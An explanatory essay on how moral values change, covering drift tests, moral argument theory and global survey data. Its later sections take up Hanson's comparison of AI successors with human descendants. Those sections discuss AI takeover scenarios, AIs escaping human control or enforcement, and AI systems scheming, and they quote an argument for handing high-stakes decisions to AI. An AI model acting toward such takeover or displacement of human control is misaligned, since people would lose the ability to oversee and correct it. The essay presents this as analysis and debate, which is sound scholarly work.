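The *frequency increment test* comes from population genetics, and linguists have borrowed it to study how words and grammar change. Karjus, Kirby and colleagues (2018), in *Challenges in detecting evolutionary forces in language change using diachronic corpora*, describe how it works. For each pair of successive measurements, the researcher divides the change in a variant's share *v* by a measure of how much chance could have moved it in the time *t* between them:

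*Y = (vᵢ − vᵢ₋₁) / √(2vᵢ₋₁(1 − vᵢ₋₁)(tᵢ − tᵢ₋₁))*.

Under drift these scaled changes should average zero, which an ordinary t-test can check. Here are two invented series for the percentage of people who approve of something, measured every ten years:

| Year | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady series | 30 | 36 | 41 | 49 | 55 | 60 |
| Jagged series | 30 | 45 | 38 | 56 | 47 | 60 |

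With time in decades, the scaled changes in the steady series are 0.093, 0.074, 0.115, 0.085 and 0.071. They are all positive and close together, so the test rejects drift (p < 0.001). In the jagged series they are 0.231, −0.099, 0.262, −0.128 and 0.184. Their average is about the same, but they vary too much for the test to reject drift (p ≈ 0.35).

Guerrero Montero and colleagues instead use a *likelihood-ratio test*. They fit two models to the same series, one with only chance copying and one that adds a constant push towards one variant, and compare how probable each makes the data. By a rough calculation, adding a push makes the steady series more than 5,000 times as probable, but the jagged one only about twice as probable. Because the model with a push always fits at least as well, they also simulate 1,000 series without one and count how often adding a push improves the fit as much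 as it did for the real data.

Both tests estimate the size of chance fluctuations from the series itself, not from the number of people, so neither result means quite what it seems to. Copying errors could produce the jagged series only in a group of about 14 people who copied one another once a decade, or about 140 who did so once a year. If a nation's surveys showed such a series, shared shocks or unreliable polling would be much better explanations.

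Rejecting drift doesn't rule out fashion either, because the "push" includes anything that consistently favours one variant, such as the prestige of the people who use it. *Quantifying the dynamics of topical fluctuations in language* (Karjus, Blythe and colleagues, 2018) also describes a model by Stadler and colleagues in which variants gain popularity simply because they have already been gaining it. This produces the smooth S-shaped curve that people often take as a sign of selection.

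The frequency increment test has not been very reliable on language. Newberry and colleagues applied it to 36 English verbs with competing past tenses, such as "sneaked" and "snuck", using two centuries of American texts, and found signs of selection in six. When Karjus and colleagues grouped the same texts into longer or shorter periods, they usually found a similar number of verbs under selection, but not always the same ones. "Sneak", for example, showed selection under nearly all groupings that balanced the amount of text in each period, but under none that used periods of equal length. The test can also miss a variant that rises strongly and then falls.

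The test assumes that the scaled changes are normally distributed, but 27.8 per cent of the results Guerrero Montero and colleagues obtained with it failed a check of that assumption. Their own method does not need the assumption, but its results still depend on how one divides up the years. Moral survey data would be harder to test than verb data, because in many countries researchers have asked a question only two or three times.

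The studies that found random copying in first names and pottery did not cover moral attitudes. Even names departed from random copying when researchers looked at how quickly the most popular ones changed.

A simpler test, which needs less data, is whether changes in attitudes in one period predict changes in the next. In a random walk, they would not. *Global directions of change in moral norms* (Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues, 2025) applied this test to 25 moral issues in surveys from around the world, splitting each record near its middle. Issues on which opinion had moved fast in one direction in the earlier period tended to move the same way in the later one, with a correlation of 0.66. The true correlation may be higher, because the middle survey ended one period and began the next, so an error in it would have pushed the two measured changes in opposite directions. This is good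 evidence that recent moral attitudes have not simply followed a random walk, though a long-lasting fashion could also produce this correlation.

### Moral argument theory

The same research group's theory of what sets the direction starts from *moral foundations theory*, which sorts moral arguments into a few basic kinds. Appeals to harm, fairness and liberty are *individualizing* because they concern what happens to individuals, while appeals to loyalty, authority and purity are *binding* because they concern a group and its order. In questionnaires, liberals (in the theory's sense) give weight mainly to individualizing arguments, while conservatives give weight to both kinds.

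An opinion's *argument advantage* is how much better appeals to harm, fairness and liberty support it than they support its opposite. People who favour gay marriage usually appeal to fairness and liberty, while opponents usually appeal to purity and authority, so acceptance has the advantage. Since the arguments for acceptance can persuade nearly everyone and those against it mostly persuade conservatives, acceptance is likely to spread.

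In the group's mathematical model, people occasionally hear an argument for someone else's opinion and may change their minds. Let *q* be the share of liberals in the population, and let *l* and *c* be the shares of liberals and conservatives who hold the opinion with the advantage. The share in the whole population is then *m = ql + (1 − q)c*. Let *a* be the size of the advantage, between 0 and 1, and let *k* combine the chance of hearing an argument with the chance that a suitable one persuades. The changes in each round are

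*l′ − l = k[(1 − l)m − (1 − a)l(1 − m)]*

*c′ − c = kq(l − c)*.

The first line is the number of liberals who switch to the opinion minus the number who leave it. Fewer leave because liberals find the arguments against it less persuasive. Conservatives find both sides' arguments equally persuasive, so they move only because they hear one side more often. For example, suppose half the population is liberal, both groups start evenly divided, *a* is 0.5 and *k* is 0.1. After one round, 51.25 per cent of liberals hold the opinion, and conservatives have not moved. After ten rounds, 61 per cent of liberals and 52 per cent of conservatives hold it, and after twenty the figures are 69 and 57 per cent.

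The model reduces to chance copying in a population without liberals, where opinion would not move in either direction on average. In a population of only liberals, the advantage would act like the constant push in the likelihood-ratio test. In a mixed population, the arguments determine the direction of change, but conservatives end up with the better-supported opinion by responding to what they hear around them, which is closer to copying than to weighing reasons.

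The group first tested the theory in the United States. Strimling, Vartanova and colleagues note in *Trends in public opinion* that Americans' views changed greatly on gay rights but hardly at all on abortion. In 2019 they published an analysis of 74 moral issues over 44 years. Jansson and Strimling (2025) report in *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives* that support from individualizing arguments explained more than half of the variation in how fast opinion changed, while binding arguments explained little. A later comparison of 27 issues found almost the same pattern of change in Britain.

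### A test in 94 societies

Britain and the United States share a language and much of their culture, so Strimling and colleagues extended the test to 33 issues in 94 societies. They took opinion data from the World Values Survey, the European Values Study and the International Social Survey Programme. No society had data on every issue.

To measure argument advantage, they recruited 965 people online, 628 in the United States and 337 in Greece. Each participant gave their opinions on a random selection of the issues, then rated how well different kinds of argument could support each opinion and its opposite. The Greek and American ratings were almost identical, with an agreement of 0.96, where 1 is perfect. Men agreed closely with women, and younger participants with older ones. People who disagree about an issue such as abortion can apparently still agree about which arguments support each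 side.

Strimling and colleagues measured opinion change in log-odds per decade. The odds of an opinion are the share of people who hold it divided by the share who don't, and a constant change in log-odds multiplies the odds by the same factor every decade. For the view that homosexuality can be justified, the average rate is about 0.65, and

*e^0.65 = 1.9*.

Suppose 30 per cent of a country accepts homosexuality. The odds are 0.3 / 0.7 = 0.43. A decade later the odds are 0.82, so 45 per cent accept it. After another decade, 61 per cent do.

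The results for nine opinions, using all the available data, show how varied the record is:

| Opinion | Argument advantage | Change in log-odds per decade |
|---|---|---|
| Homosexuality can be justified | 0.57 | +0.64 |
| Legal immigrants should have the same rights as citizens | 0.47 | −0.24 |
| Divorce can be justified | 0.44 | +0.36 |
| Taking soft drugs can be justified | 0.23 | +0.53 |
| Abortion can be justified | 0.20 | +0.24 |
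| Adultery can be justified | 0.07 | −0.25 |
| Keeping money one has found can be justified | 0.00 | +0.34 |
| Parents beating their children can be justified | −0.28 | +0.14 |
| People should follow traditional gender roles | −0.45 | −0.38 |

Strimling and colleagues registered their main analysis in advance. It used two sets of issues and excluded societies that severely restrict the press. Argument advantage correlated with opinion change at 0.87 for ten issues in 50 societies, and at 0.54 for fifteen issues in 14 societies. With all 33 issues and all available societies, the correlation was 0.63, so argument advantage accounted for about 40 per cent of the variation in opinion change between issues. These are strong results for a theory that leaves out all differences between countries, including wealth, religion and law.

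The theory also implies that opinion should move faster where more people are liberal, as the theory defines the term. The researchers used earlier questionnaires about moral foundations to estimate how liberal 48 societies were. In more liberal societies, opinion had already moved further in the expected direction when the surveys began, and it moved faster afterwards. The evidence for the faster movement is weaker (p = 0.029).

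The clearest failure concerns immigrants. Raters thought that fairness, liberty and harm strongly favoured giving legal immigrants the same rights as citizens, but support for this fell. At the average rate, support that started at 50 per cent would fall to 44 per cent in a decade. Strimling and colleagues suggest that immigration increased and people worried about its economic effects, which the theory does not cover. That is plausible, and Buchanan and Powell's theory that insecurity makes people less inclusive would also have predicted the fall. But Strimling and colleagues offered their explanation after seeing the result, so it counts for less than a prediction would have.

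They do not discuss beating children, although the failure there is nearly as clear. Acceptance of it rose across the 35 countries with data, even though the opposing position has a clear argument advantage. The increase is small, equivalent to a rise from 20 to about 22 per cent in a decade, but it is in the wrong direction on an issue where the harm is obvious.

The published figures also suggest that the theory has so far explained the loosening of sexual and family norms much better than moral change in general. Sixteen of the 33 issues concern sex, marriage, gender roles or having children, and several nearly repeat one another. Homosexuality appears twice, for example, and abortion three times. Among these sixteen, the correlation between argument advantage and change is about 0.90. Among the other seventeen, which include drugs, euthanasia, lying, protest and immigration, it is only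 about 0.10, or 0.29 without immigration. Dividing the issues after seeing the results may exaggerate the contrast.

Everyday manners provide a further test. In *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2025) asked 25,422 people in 90 societies about 150 norms for behaviour in places such as offices and parks. Societies that rely more on individualizing moral foundations were more permissive overall, especially about vulgar behaviour, but stricter about behaviour with bad consequences for others. Compared with twenty years earlier, norms were more permissive overall but stricter about the most inconsiderate and the most vulgar behaviour.

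People have become stricter about inconsiderate behaviour, which fits the theory well because it shows that they have not just become more tolerant of everything. But they have also become stricter about vulgar behaviour, and this fits badly. If societies were coming to care more about liberty and less about purity, people should have become more relaxed about vulgarity, as they are in societies that already have those priorities.

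### Whether arguments change people's minds

These studies compare whole populations, so they don't show that anyone responded to an argument. Jansson and Strimling tested this with an experiment on 375 Americans, using data from 2018. Participants rated their agreement with nine moral claims on a scale from −100 to 100. A week later, one group read a short individualizing argument for each claim and rated it again, another group read binding arguments, and a control group read nothing. The average changes were:

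| | No argument | Binding argument | Individualizing argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservatives | −3.5 | +4.5 | +5.7 |
| Liberals | −3.3 | −5.5 | +5.6 |

Individualizing arguments moved both liberals and conservatives by about nine points compared with the control group. Binding arguments moved conservatives by eight points and had no clear effect on liberals. The theory requires this asymmetry, but earlier experiments had given mixed results.

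Participants in the experiment saw an argument for only one side. They answered straight away, so the experiment doesn't show whether the effect lasted. They may also have guessed what the researchers wanted, though the 201-point scale made it hard to remember and adjust an earlier answer.

The quality of the arguments may have mattered as well as their kind. The binding argument for universal healthcare described it as a way of "purifying America" from infectious diseases that the uninsured spread. A liberal who cares about purity could still reject that as a bad argument. The individualizing argument, that everyone should have access to doctors and medicine, is a better case for the same policy.

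Some of the nine claims were conservative. Participants read individualizing arguments, which appeal to harm and fairness, for banning pornography and against cutting military spending. Such arguments can thus support conservative positions, and a society that found them persuasive might become less permissive on some issues. This weakens the objection that having an argument advantage just means being liberal. It also means that the advantage on an issue could change if one side found better arguments, whereas the model assumes that it stays fixed.

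Opinion can also change without anyone being persuaded, as younger generations replace older ones, and Inglehart's theory relies mainly on this process. Jansson and Strimling argue that American opinion has moved too quickly for generational replacement to explain, and that individual liberals and conservatives have both become more liberal. But they also cite evidence that many attitudes settle early in life.

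Both may be right, but about different issues. If adult life lasts about sixty years, a sixth of all adults are replaced each decade. Even if everyone who died had condemned homosexuality and everyone who came of age accepted it, acceptance would rise by only 17 points in a decade. If acceptance were 40 points higher among the young than among the old, it would rise by about 7. But at the global average rate, acceptance starting at 30 per cent rises by 15 points in a decade, so many people must have changed their minds, except perhaps in countries with very young populations. Acceptance of abortion changes more slowly. At the average rate it rises from 40 to 46 per cent in a decade, which replacement alone could explain.

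Using two large American surveys, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2022) found that liberals who discussed politics more often were more likely to hold liberal opinions on moral issues, while discussion made little difference among conservatives. This fits the theory, which predicts that liberals are easier to move in one direction. But liberals who often talk about politics also learn which opinions their friends expect of them, so conformity rather than good arguments could explain the result.

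### Diverging national values

Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, found that countries have become less alike in their values, though one might expect the opposite if arguments move opinion in the same direction everywhere. They used World Values Survey answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022, and measured how far apart the national averages were on 40 questions. The averages moved apart on 27 of them. The spread grew by 141 per cent on homosexuality, 94 per cent on prostitution, 61 per cent on euthanasia and 42 per cent on whether children should learn obedience.

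Australia and Pakistan, for example, grew further apart in their attitudes to obedience and divorce. The share of Australians who named obedience as an important quality in a child fell from 39 per cent in the country's first survey to 18 per cent in its latest, while the share of Pakistanis rose from 32 to 49 per cent. On a scale from 0 to 1, average acceptance of divorce rose from 0.45 to 0.74 in Australia, but only from 0.10 to 0.15 in Pakistan.

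Jackson and Medvedev found the same divergence among the 33 countries with data from the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s, so it did not arise only because new countries joined the survey over the years. On the seven questions where countries diverged most, the gaps widened mainly in the first five waves of the survey and then levelled off. Countries in the same region grew more alike.

Countries can move in the same direction and still diverge if they move at different speeds. Suppose 20 per cent of people in each of two countries accept homosexuality, and the log-odds of acceptance rise by 0.65 a decade in one and by 0.15 in the other. After thirty years the shares are 64 and 28 per cent. The gap would later shrink if acceptance kept rising in both countries, since it can't exceed 100 per cent. *Cultures and Persons* reports that emancipative values rose in almost all the nations Welzel studied,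 but fastest in knowledge economies and slowest in traditional ones. Moral argument theory likewise predicts that more liberal societies will move first.

Different speeds can't explain all of the divergence, though. Pakistanis came to value obedience more, while Australians came to value it less. On the seven questions with the greatest divergence, averages in Asia and Africa were roughly stable, while those in Europe, Oceania and the Americas became more liberal.

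Strimling and colleagues found similar patterns of change when they divided countries randomly into two groups, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.95 across 300 random divisions. But a random division puts some European and some African countries in each group, so the groups would resemble each other even if the two continents were changing in different ways. Dividing the countries by region would be a harder test of whether the direction of change is global.

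The results strengthen Hanson's objection to Huemer that moral learning should be worldwide. Bias might explain why some countries lag behind, but Huemer must also explain why people in countries with access to the same arguments for forty years now disagree more than before. Fashion explains the regional pattern more easily, since people tend to imitate their neighbours. Jackson and Medvedev also found that countries with similar incomes held similar values throughout the period, so wealth explains part of the pattern too.

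### From persuasive arguments to good reasons

Argument advantage is close to a direct measure of whether change tracks reasons. The theory implies that opinion moved because of the arguments, and would have moved the other way if they had favoured the other side. But drawing that conclusion from the surveys raises three difficulties.

The raters judged the arguments after much of the change they were helping to explain had already happened. Americans and Greeks in the 2020s have grown up hearing gay rights defended in terms of fairness and liberty, and they may see those arguments as applicable partly because the campaign succeeded. In 1790 many people would have said that arguments about fairness and harm both favoured the planters, who had bought their slaves legally and claimed that slaves were better off under their care. Strimling and colleagues point out that American opinion on moral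 issues has followed stable trends, as it should if the arguments have stayed the same. They have also used the theory to predict later changes in American opinion. Those predictions can't be products of hindsight, but when trends are stable, simply extending them would also have worked well.

A third factor may have produced both the appeal of individualizing arguments and the change in opinion. Across the 33 issues, change correlated at 0.63 with support from individualizing arguments and at −0.65 with support from binding ones. Because these correlations are nearly equal and opposite, the global data can't show whether fairness gained influence or authority and purity lost it. If wealth and security made people less religious and less deferential, norms that rested on religion or deference would weaken even if nobody found a better argument against them. The American results, in which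 binding arguments explained little, are some evidence against this explanation.

Wealth alone is not a complete rival explanation, because it isn't obvious why attitudes in a richer country should change faster on homosexuality than on abortion. Strimling and colleagues say that modernization theorists have not yet tried to explain such differences. Inglehart and Welzel could try by rating how much each norm restricts personal choice and checking whether that predicts change better than argument advantage does. Wealth may also be partly a result of changing values. In *Cultures and Persons*, Welzel analyzes 49 nations and finds that rising wealth and rising emancipative values each predicted the other, though he had to estimate some of the earlier figures.

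The remaining difficulty would exist even if arguments had caused every change. The Institute for Futures Studies' *Built-in moral tilt in the public debate*, a summary of the persuasion experiment, quotes Strimling as explaining that arguments about care and fairness can move both sides, while more conservative arguments mostly persuade conservatives. This tilt shows what persuades audiences, not that loyalty, authority and purity are bad reasons, and MacIntyre and Deneen would deny that they are. If most people cared more about purity than fairness, the tilt would reverse, and opinion would follow it just as steadily.

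Argument advantage measures which considerations people can cite for an opinion, regardless of whether what they cite is true. Eugenicists, for example, said that sterilization would prevent suffering. Raters would have to count this as an appeal to harm even though the biology was wrong.

Researchers could reduce this gap by studying arguments made before opinion changed. Parliamentary debates, newspapers and petitions record what each side said at the time, and historians can often check the factual claims. There would be much stronger evidence that the change responded to good reasons if opinion followed arguments whose claims were true, and reversed when people learned that a claim was false. If false claims about harm moved opinion just as far and for just as long, the surveys would be measuring little besides persuasion.

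## What each explanation implies for AI successors

Whether past values changed for good reasons matters for Robin Hanson's claim that AI successors with strange values would be much like human descendants with strange values. He made the case on his blog, Overcoming Bias, in April 2023, when many people who had seen ChatGPT were calling for a pause in AI development. In outline:

1. Human beings are culturally very plastic, as anthropologists have shown.
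2. Over the last 100,000 years cultures have changed greatly, at roughly the pace of technological and economic change.
3. That pace will probably rise more than fiftyfold in the next century or so.
4. So even without AI, our descendants will soon have values very different from ours.

AI researchers call a system *aligned* if it reliably does what people want, and Hanson says these descendants would be "unaligned" too. If they appear soon enough, people alive today will have to live alongside these more powerful descendants and may come into conflict with them. He concludes that most fear of AI is fear of change.

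Many people worry more specifically about *foom*, in which a single AI rapidly improves itself, takes over and kills everyone. Hanson sees three differences between foom and his own scenario. The successors would be machines, though he doubts this can matter much. They would change faster, though he finds this implausible. And a single AI would be less likely than a whole society to respect the property of obsolete humans. Hanson concedes a lot by granting this last difference, since most people who fear AI want above all to survive it.

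His premises imply a remarkable speed. The world economy has doubled about eight times since 1700, and Hanson puts the current doubling time at about fifteen years. If growth became fifty times faster, another eight doublings would take

*8 × 15 / 50 = 2.4 years*.

If values kept pace, they would change as much in two and a half years as they have since 1700. Human values are unlikely to change that fast, because any change in them depends partly on new generations replacing old ones. AI systems or digital copies of human brains might manage it if they thought and multiplied much faster than people.

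Hanson's later work also makes the third premise hard to keep without AI. He now expects falling fertility to end innovation unless cheap human-level AI prevents it. If he is right, growth without AI should slow down, and by his second premise, so should value change. He can still say that human values will eventually be far from ours, but the claim that this will happen soon depends on AI or something close to it.

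Hanson adds that anyone who expects AI systems to be much less aligned than human descendants must think humans are much less likely than AI systems to kill the generations before them, however fast human culture changes. He asks how sure we are of that. South Korea is mildly reassuring, since support for filial duty collapsed there within twenty years and nobody proposed killing the old. But during China's Cultural Revolution, students beat teachers to death in the name of new values.

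### Hanson's reply to Yudkowsky and Soares

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that training an AI to behave well tells us little about what it will want once it becomes far more powerful. Natural selection gave humans a taste for sugar, which provides energy, but humans later invented sucralose, which tastes sweet and provides almost none. An AI trained to be helpful might likewise come to want some substitute for helpfulness that its makers never imagined. Most such goals would be easier to achieve without humans in the way, so Yudkowsky and Soares expect a powerful AI to kill us.

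In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), Hanson replies that this argument proves too much, because it would apply to other people's great-grandchildren as well as to machines. If we divide all the future creatures that selection or training will have changed into a small "us" and a large "them", we can't predict what "they" will want, and they will be stronger, so by the same reasoning they will kill us.

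Hanson considers two objections to this. The first is that AI will change faster than people. He answers that human culture would change fast too, and that what matters is how many events a creature lives through, not how many years pass. The second is that human desires are less pliable than an AI's, but he thinks culture makes them nearly as pliable. He also doubts that joy is rare among possible minds, that training is no guide at all to later wants, and that people can influence an AI only at the start, since they might have a long time to reward some kinds of behaviour and discourage others.

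The objection works against Hanson's summary of the book, because the summary contains no premise specific to AI. It works less well against the book itself. In a passage Hanson quotes, Yudkowsky and Soares predict that AI will have a psychology almost wholly unlike anything human evolution and culture have produced. Human descendants, however odd their customs, would still have human brains, and each child would start life with much the same drives as its ancestors. Hanson suspects that Yudkowsky and Soares think culture matters little compared with DNA. The real disagreement is probably about how much culture matters, and showing that the argument generalizes doesn't settle that.

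### Carlsmith's response

In *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?* (2024), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has since joined the AI company Anthropic, supposes for the sake of argument that Hanson is right about history. On this view, competition, accident and economic growth have changed human values much more than reflection has. Carlsmith also supposes that our descendants would build a world that we would find worthless even if we understood it fully. He concludes that anyone who cares about the future would then have a reason to fear human drift as well, but no reason to stop fearing AI. *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk* also objects that earlier humans did not endorse value drift. Hanson has since moved some way towards this view and now fears that cultural drift will ruin modern societies.

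Carlsmith argues that influencing future values need not be brainwashing. In his example, a boulder is rolling towards a button that will create Sally, who wants to fill the universe with paperclips. Someone who diverts the boulder to another button, which creates the more scrupulous Bill, does nothing to Sally's mind, because Sally never exists. Carlsmith is still uneasy about controlling what later people will value, and thinks Hanson is right to connect this unease with the control of AI.

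Hanson asks whether we aren't glad that the ancient Greeks didn't try to make their descendants more Greek. Carlsmith thinks this is the wrong test, because nearly every creature is glad that it came to exist with its own values. Even beings who wanted to maximize suffering would be glad that nobody had prevented them from existing. The better test is whether the *Greeks* would be glad, after reflection, that they had left us alone. On one traditional view, Aristotle would be. If we explained to him why nobody is a slave by nature, he would agree, and would see that preventing abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards. Hanson can't easily give this answer, since he denies that reason had much to do with the change.

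The test probably gives different results for different changes. Lantz's *Tales from the Drift Wars* paraphrases a debate in which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says that most people from the past would, on reflection, accept our view of slavery. Hanson lists other changes that would trouble them, including that we neglect their gods and family lineages and have less respect for elders. Both may be right. Aristotle defended slavery partly by claiming that some people cannot direct their own lives, and evidence could have corrected him, but it is harder to think of a fact that would make a Roman accept the neglect of his ancestors.

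Carlsmith also questions Hanson's claim that AI values will stay fairly close to ours. Hanson expects companies to design AI systems for roles humans now fill, and he expects law and social pressure to restrain those systems as they restrain people. Carlsmith replies that an AI could learn to do a human job without acquiring human values. He adds that laws may do little to restrain AI systems that hold most of the power needed to enforce those laws.

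### What AI successors would need

How far Hanson's comparison holds depends on what changed human values. For each explanation, the table lists what AI successors would need for their values to change in the same way, though such a change could still be bad.

| Explanation | What changed human values | What AI successors would need |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency reasoning | People noticed that they judged similar cases differently | A disposition to revise their values when judgements conflict, and a largely human view of which differences matter |
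| Moral discovery | People recognized moral truths | A reliable way to recognize those truths, and the motivation to act on them |
| Problem-solving with the affected heard | The victims of a practice made others listen | Institutions that let people complain and make their complaints costly to ignore |
| Material conditions | People's work and security changed | Circumstances that reward treating people well, and motives that respond to circumstances as human motives do |
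| Fashion | People copied the majority or those they admired | A tendency to copy, with humans still among those they copy |
| Selection among cultures | Groups with adaptive norms outlasted other groups | Many competing groups with different norms, which they pass on and which affect their survival |

An AI might reason consistently about moral cases without being disposed to act on its conclusions. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith expects advanced systems to be able to reason this way sooner or later, and worries more about whether they will be disposed to. He also suspects that the way humans reflect is partly peculiar to them. If two reasoners start from our existing moral practices and ask whether scientists may experiment on pigs, they might extend those practices differently without either making a mistake. People would then have to teach an AI how they extend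 their own values, as well as how to avoid contradictions.

If Michael Huemer is right that careful thinkers can recognize moral truths, AI successors might be better at it than we are. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues for eventually letting such systems make most high-stakes decisions, and notes that each generation already takes over from the last. The systems would first need to show strong evidence that they aren't scheming, an aptitude for philosophy, stable preferences that change only for good reasons, and a record of handling smaller decisions well. If there are no moral truths, Bentham's Bulldog would have them aim for a compromise among the views that people would reach after ideal reflection. Yudkowsky is less hopeful about reflection. He points out that failed predictions can correct an agent's false beliefs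 about the world, but nothing comparable corrects its goals if they are wrong.

On Elizabeth Anderson's account, moral progress depends instead on whether the people affected can put pressure on those in power. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, told Rob Wiblin in an August 2025 interview that Western states have treated their citizens well for two or three centuries because those states needed them. If machines did all the work and fighting, people could no longer exert pressure by striking. An AI successor could then reason superbly and still misjudge what people need, because it would never have to answer to them.

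Duvenaud's argument is mainly materialist and would apply even if every AI did exactly what its owner wanted. If democracy spread because free and educated citizens made countries richer and stronger, it may retreat once such citizens no longer do. AI could therefore reverse some liberalization without having any values of its own. Security might also affect machines differently, because they did not evolve the human response to threats that Buchanan and Powell describe.

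Copying is probably the easiest mechanism for AI systems to share. *Machine culture* describes chatbots as sources from which people now learn their culture, and *The dynamics of cultural systems* (2026) describes language models as products of human culture that have begun to filter and recombine it. In the earlier model of conformist copying, the outcome depends on the relative numbers of people and AI systems. If AI systems outnumber people nine to one, and all the people hold norm A while all the AI systems hold norm B, norm A's share falls from 10 per cent to 2.8 per cent after one round and 0.2 per cent after two. Nearly all the people would give up their norm without being forced to or given a reason.

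Hanson would expect selection to decide in the end which successors prevail. In an interview for the podcast The Trajectory, he warns that a more adaptive successor will probably replace the present world order. Duvenaud fears that unrestrained competition favours beings that grow for the sake of growing. For now, people decide which AI systems to build and keep. The philosopher Maarten Boudry, whom a reader quotes in reply to Hanson, compares this to breeding dogs for friendliness, but the comparison is encouraging only while people keep making those choices.

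*Why You Don't Believe in Xhosa Prophecies* calls cultural evolution that runs on AI systems an existential risk. In 1856 and 1857, many Xhosa people in southern Africa killed their cattle because of a prophecy, and tens of thousands starved. A human culture that destroys its own members tends to disappear with them, but norms carried by AI systems could destroy people and keep spreading.

### If past change tracked reasons

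If good reasons produced most of liberalization, Hanson's comparison fails for any AI whose values change for unrelated causes, such as a company altering its training to sell more subscriptions. It still holds for an AI that revises its values for the kinds of reasons that persuaded abolitionists, because that AI would be continuing the same process, perhaps more carefully than people did.

The mechanism alone is not quite enough, because good reasoning from different starting values can lead to different conclusions. Consistency reasoning could count against slavery because slaveholders already valued freedom for some people. An AI that gave no weight to anyone's freedom could make its values fully consistent without freeing anybody. So the comparison holds only if AI successors share both the human way of revising values and enough of the values it starts from. Experiments on AI systems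 can partly test for both. They can't show whether people will still be able to make powerful AI systems listen, which depends on institutions and on who holds power.

### If past change was arbitrary

The view that fashion, accident and economic change caused most historical value change supports Hanson's argument only if AI values would vary within a range similar to the human one. A woman may accept that she can't predict her great-grandchildren's values because she still expects them to dislike pain and care about some of the people around them. In Lantz's paraphrase, Mowshowitz says he would be mostly content with a galaxy run on the values of China in 2000 BC, and he attributes this to features that biological humans share.

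The random-walk model can represent such a limit. Suppose that a society's values take a random step each year but also move back by 1 per cent of their distance from a centre that human biology sets. If the expected squared length of a step is 1, as before, the expected squared distances between the values of two periods are:

| Years apart | Without a pull to the centre | With a pull to the centre |
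|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9.6 |
| 100 | 100 | 64 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 |

The two kinds of drift look almost the same over a decade, and the pull makes a large difference only in the long run. Hanson thinks the pull on human values is weak. When the AI researcher Katja Grace suggested to him that core values such as happiness had hardly changed, he answered that ancient people cared much less about happiness than we do. But norms of caring for family and returning favours appear almost everywhere, so there is probably some limit to how far human values drift.

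There are good reasons to expect AI values to start within the human range. Carlsmith (2025) points out in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that language models acquire concepts such as honesty early because developers train them on vast amounts of human writing. By contrast, natural selection could not aim human motives directly at genetic fitness, because early humans had no concept of it. Hanson adds that companies will want their products to act as if they shared our values, and that children acquire values under similar pressure at home and at school.

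The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the classic argument on the other side, in an article that Hot Air reposted as *You should be terrified of superintelligent machines* (2014). He argues that even an alien would be a product of evolution, so it would probably care about things like food, injury and offspring, while an AI need not care about any of them. Carlsmith also thinks AI motives will probably be strange in important ways. He compares them to image classifiers, which are often reliable enough for practical use but fail on doctored pictures that would not fool a person.

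How strange AI successors' motives would be depends partly on how predictable the results of training are. In a reply to Hanson's essay, Falk Lieder argues that the human taste for sucralose was foreseeable, since evolution gives animals rough detectors for useful things and close imitations trigger them too. Erich Grunewald answers that nobody could have foreseen poetry or monasticism. Both examples fall within a wide but limited range of human motives. Monks give up sex and property, but they still eat, make friends and worry about their reputations.

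The case for a shared range mostly concerns where AI values begin, but the table suggests that what happens afterwards matters more. Each human generation starts again with the same inborn drives, whereas developers may train new AI systems partly on what old ones wrote. People could take the place of those drives by correcting each new system against human judgement, but only while they controlled the training. AI successors, by definition, hold most of the influence people now have.

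Carlsmith suggests elsewhere that even the range of human values might be too wide. Yudkowsky has argued that small errors in an AI's values could make the future worthless if the AI pursued them with enough power. Carlsmith asks why the same would not be true of small differences between people's values. Classical utilitarians want to maximize happiness minus suffering, while negative utilitarians want only to minimize suffering. They agree about most everyday cases, but with the power to rearrange the universe, the first would fill it with bliss and the second might leave it empty. Carlsmith doubts that anyone should build an AI whose values need to be trusted so much. He would prefer systems that follow instructions safely, even though their motives could be rather alien. Such systems would not be successors while people still gave the instructions. If AI systems did succeed us, values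 within the human range would be only somewhat reassuring, since that range includes the values of Atlantic slave traders.

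## Whether AI systems can change their values for good reasons

An AI system that started with the values of a slave trader would be less dangerous if it could correct them. People sometimes correct such values. John Newton captained slave ships until 1754, but he did not publish his pamphlet against the trade until 1788, when a campaign against it had already begun.

Most chatbots learn their values largely from people's judgements at the time of training. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people choose the better of two answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the chatbot to give answers that this second model rates highly. If these people share a moral mistake, the chatbot will probably learn it. A chatbot trained this way in 1700 would have treated slavery as normal and repeated that view to everyone who asked for advice.

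### Learning from nine centuries of text

In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made the first attempt to turn moral progress into a training target. They collected 38 gigabytes of text from 1221 to 2022. For each of nine centuries, they trained two versions of Meta's language model Llama 3 on that century's text. The resulting 18 models stand in for people of the past. The researchers then gave each model a questionnaire of 5,104 items and converted its answers into 19 numbers, which measure such things as how strongly the answers favor loyalty or oppose deception. They counted two models as close if their numbers formed a similar pattern.

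An AI system goes through the centuries in order and faces one of three tasks:

| Task | What the system has to do | Best score | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | Match the values of each century as it arrives | 7.0 | 8 |
| Predict | Match the values of later centuries | 31.7 | 45 |
| Co-evolve | Influence simulated people so that their values approach those of later centuries | 39.0 | 45 |

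The simplest method retrains the system on each new century's preferences. Other methods extrapolate from earlier centuries to the next. Suppose a score of −1 means the first of two answers is preferred and +1 means the second is. If the eighteenth-century model outputs −1 and the nineteenth-century model outputs +1, a straight line through these points gives +3 for the twentieth century, so the system trains on a preference for the second answer three times as strong as the nineteenth century's. A more complex method fits a curve to the scores from three centuries.

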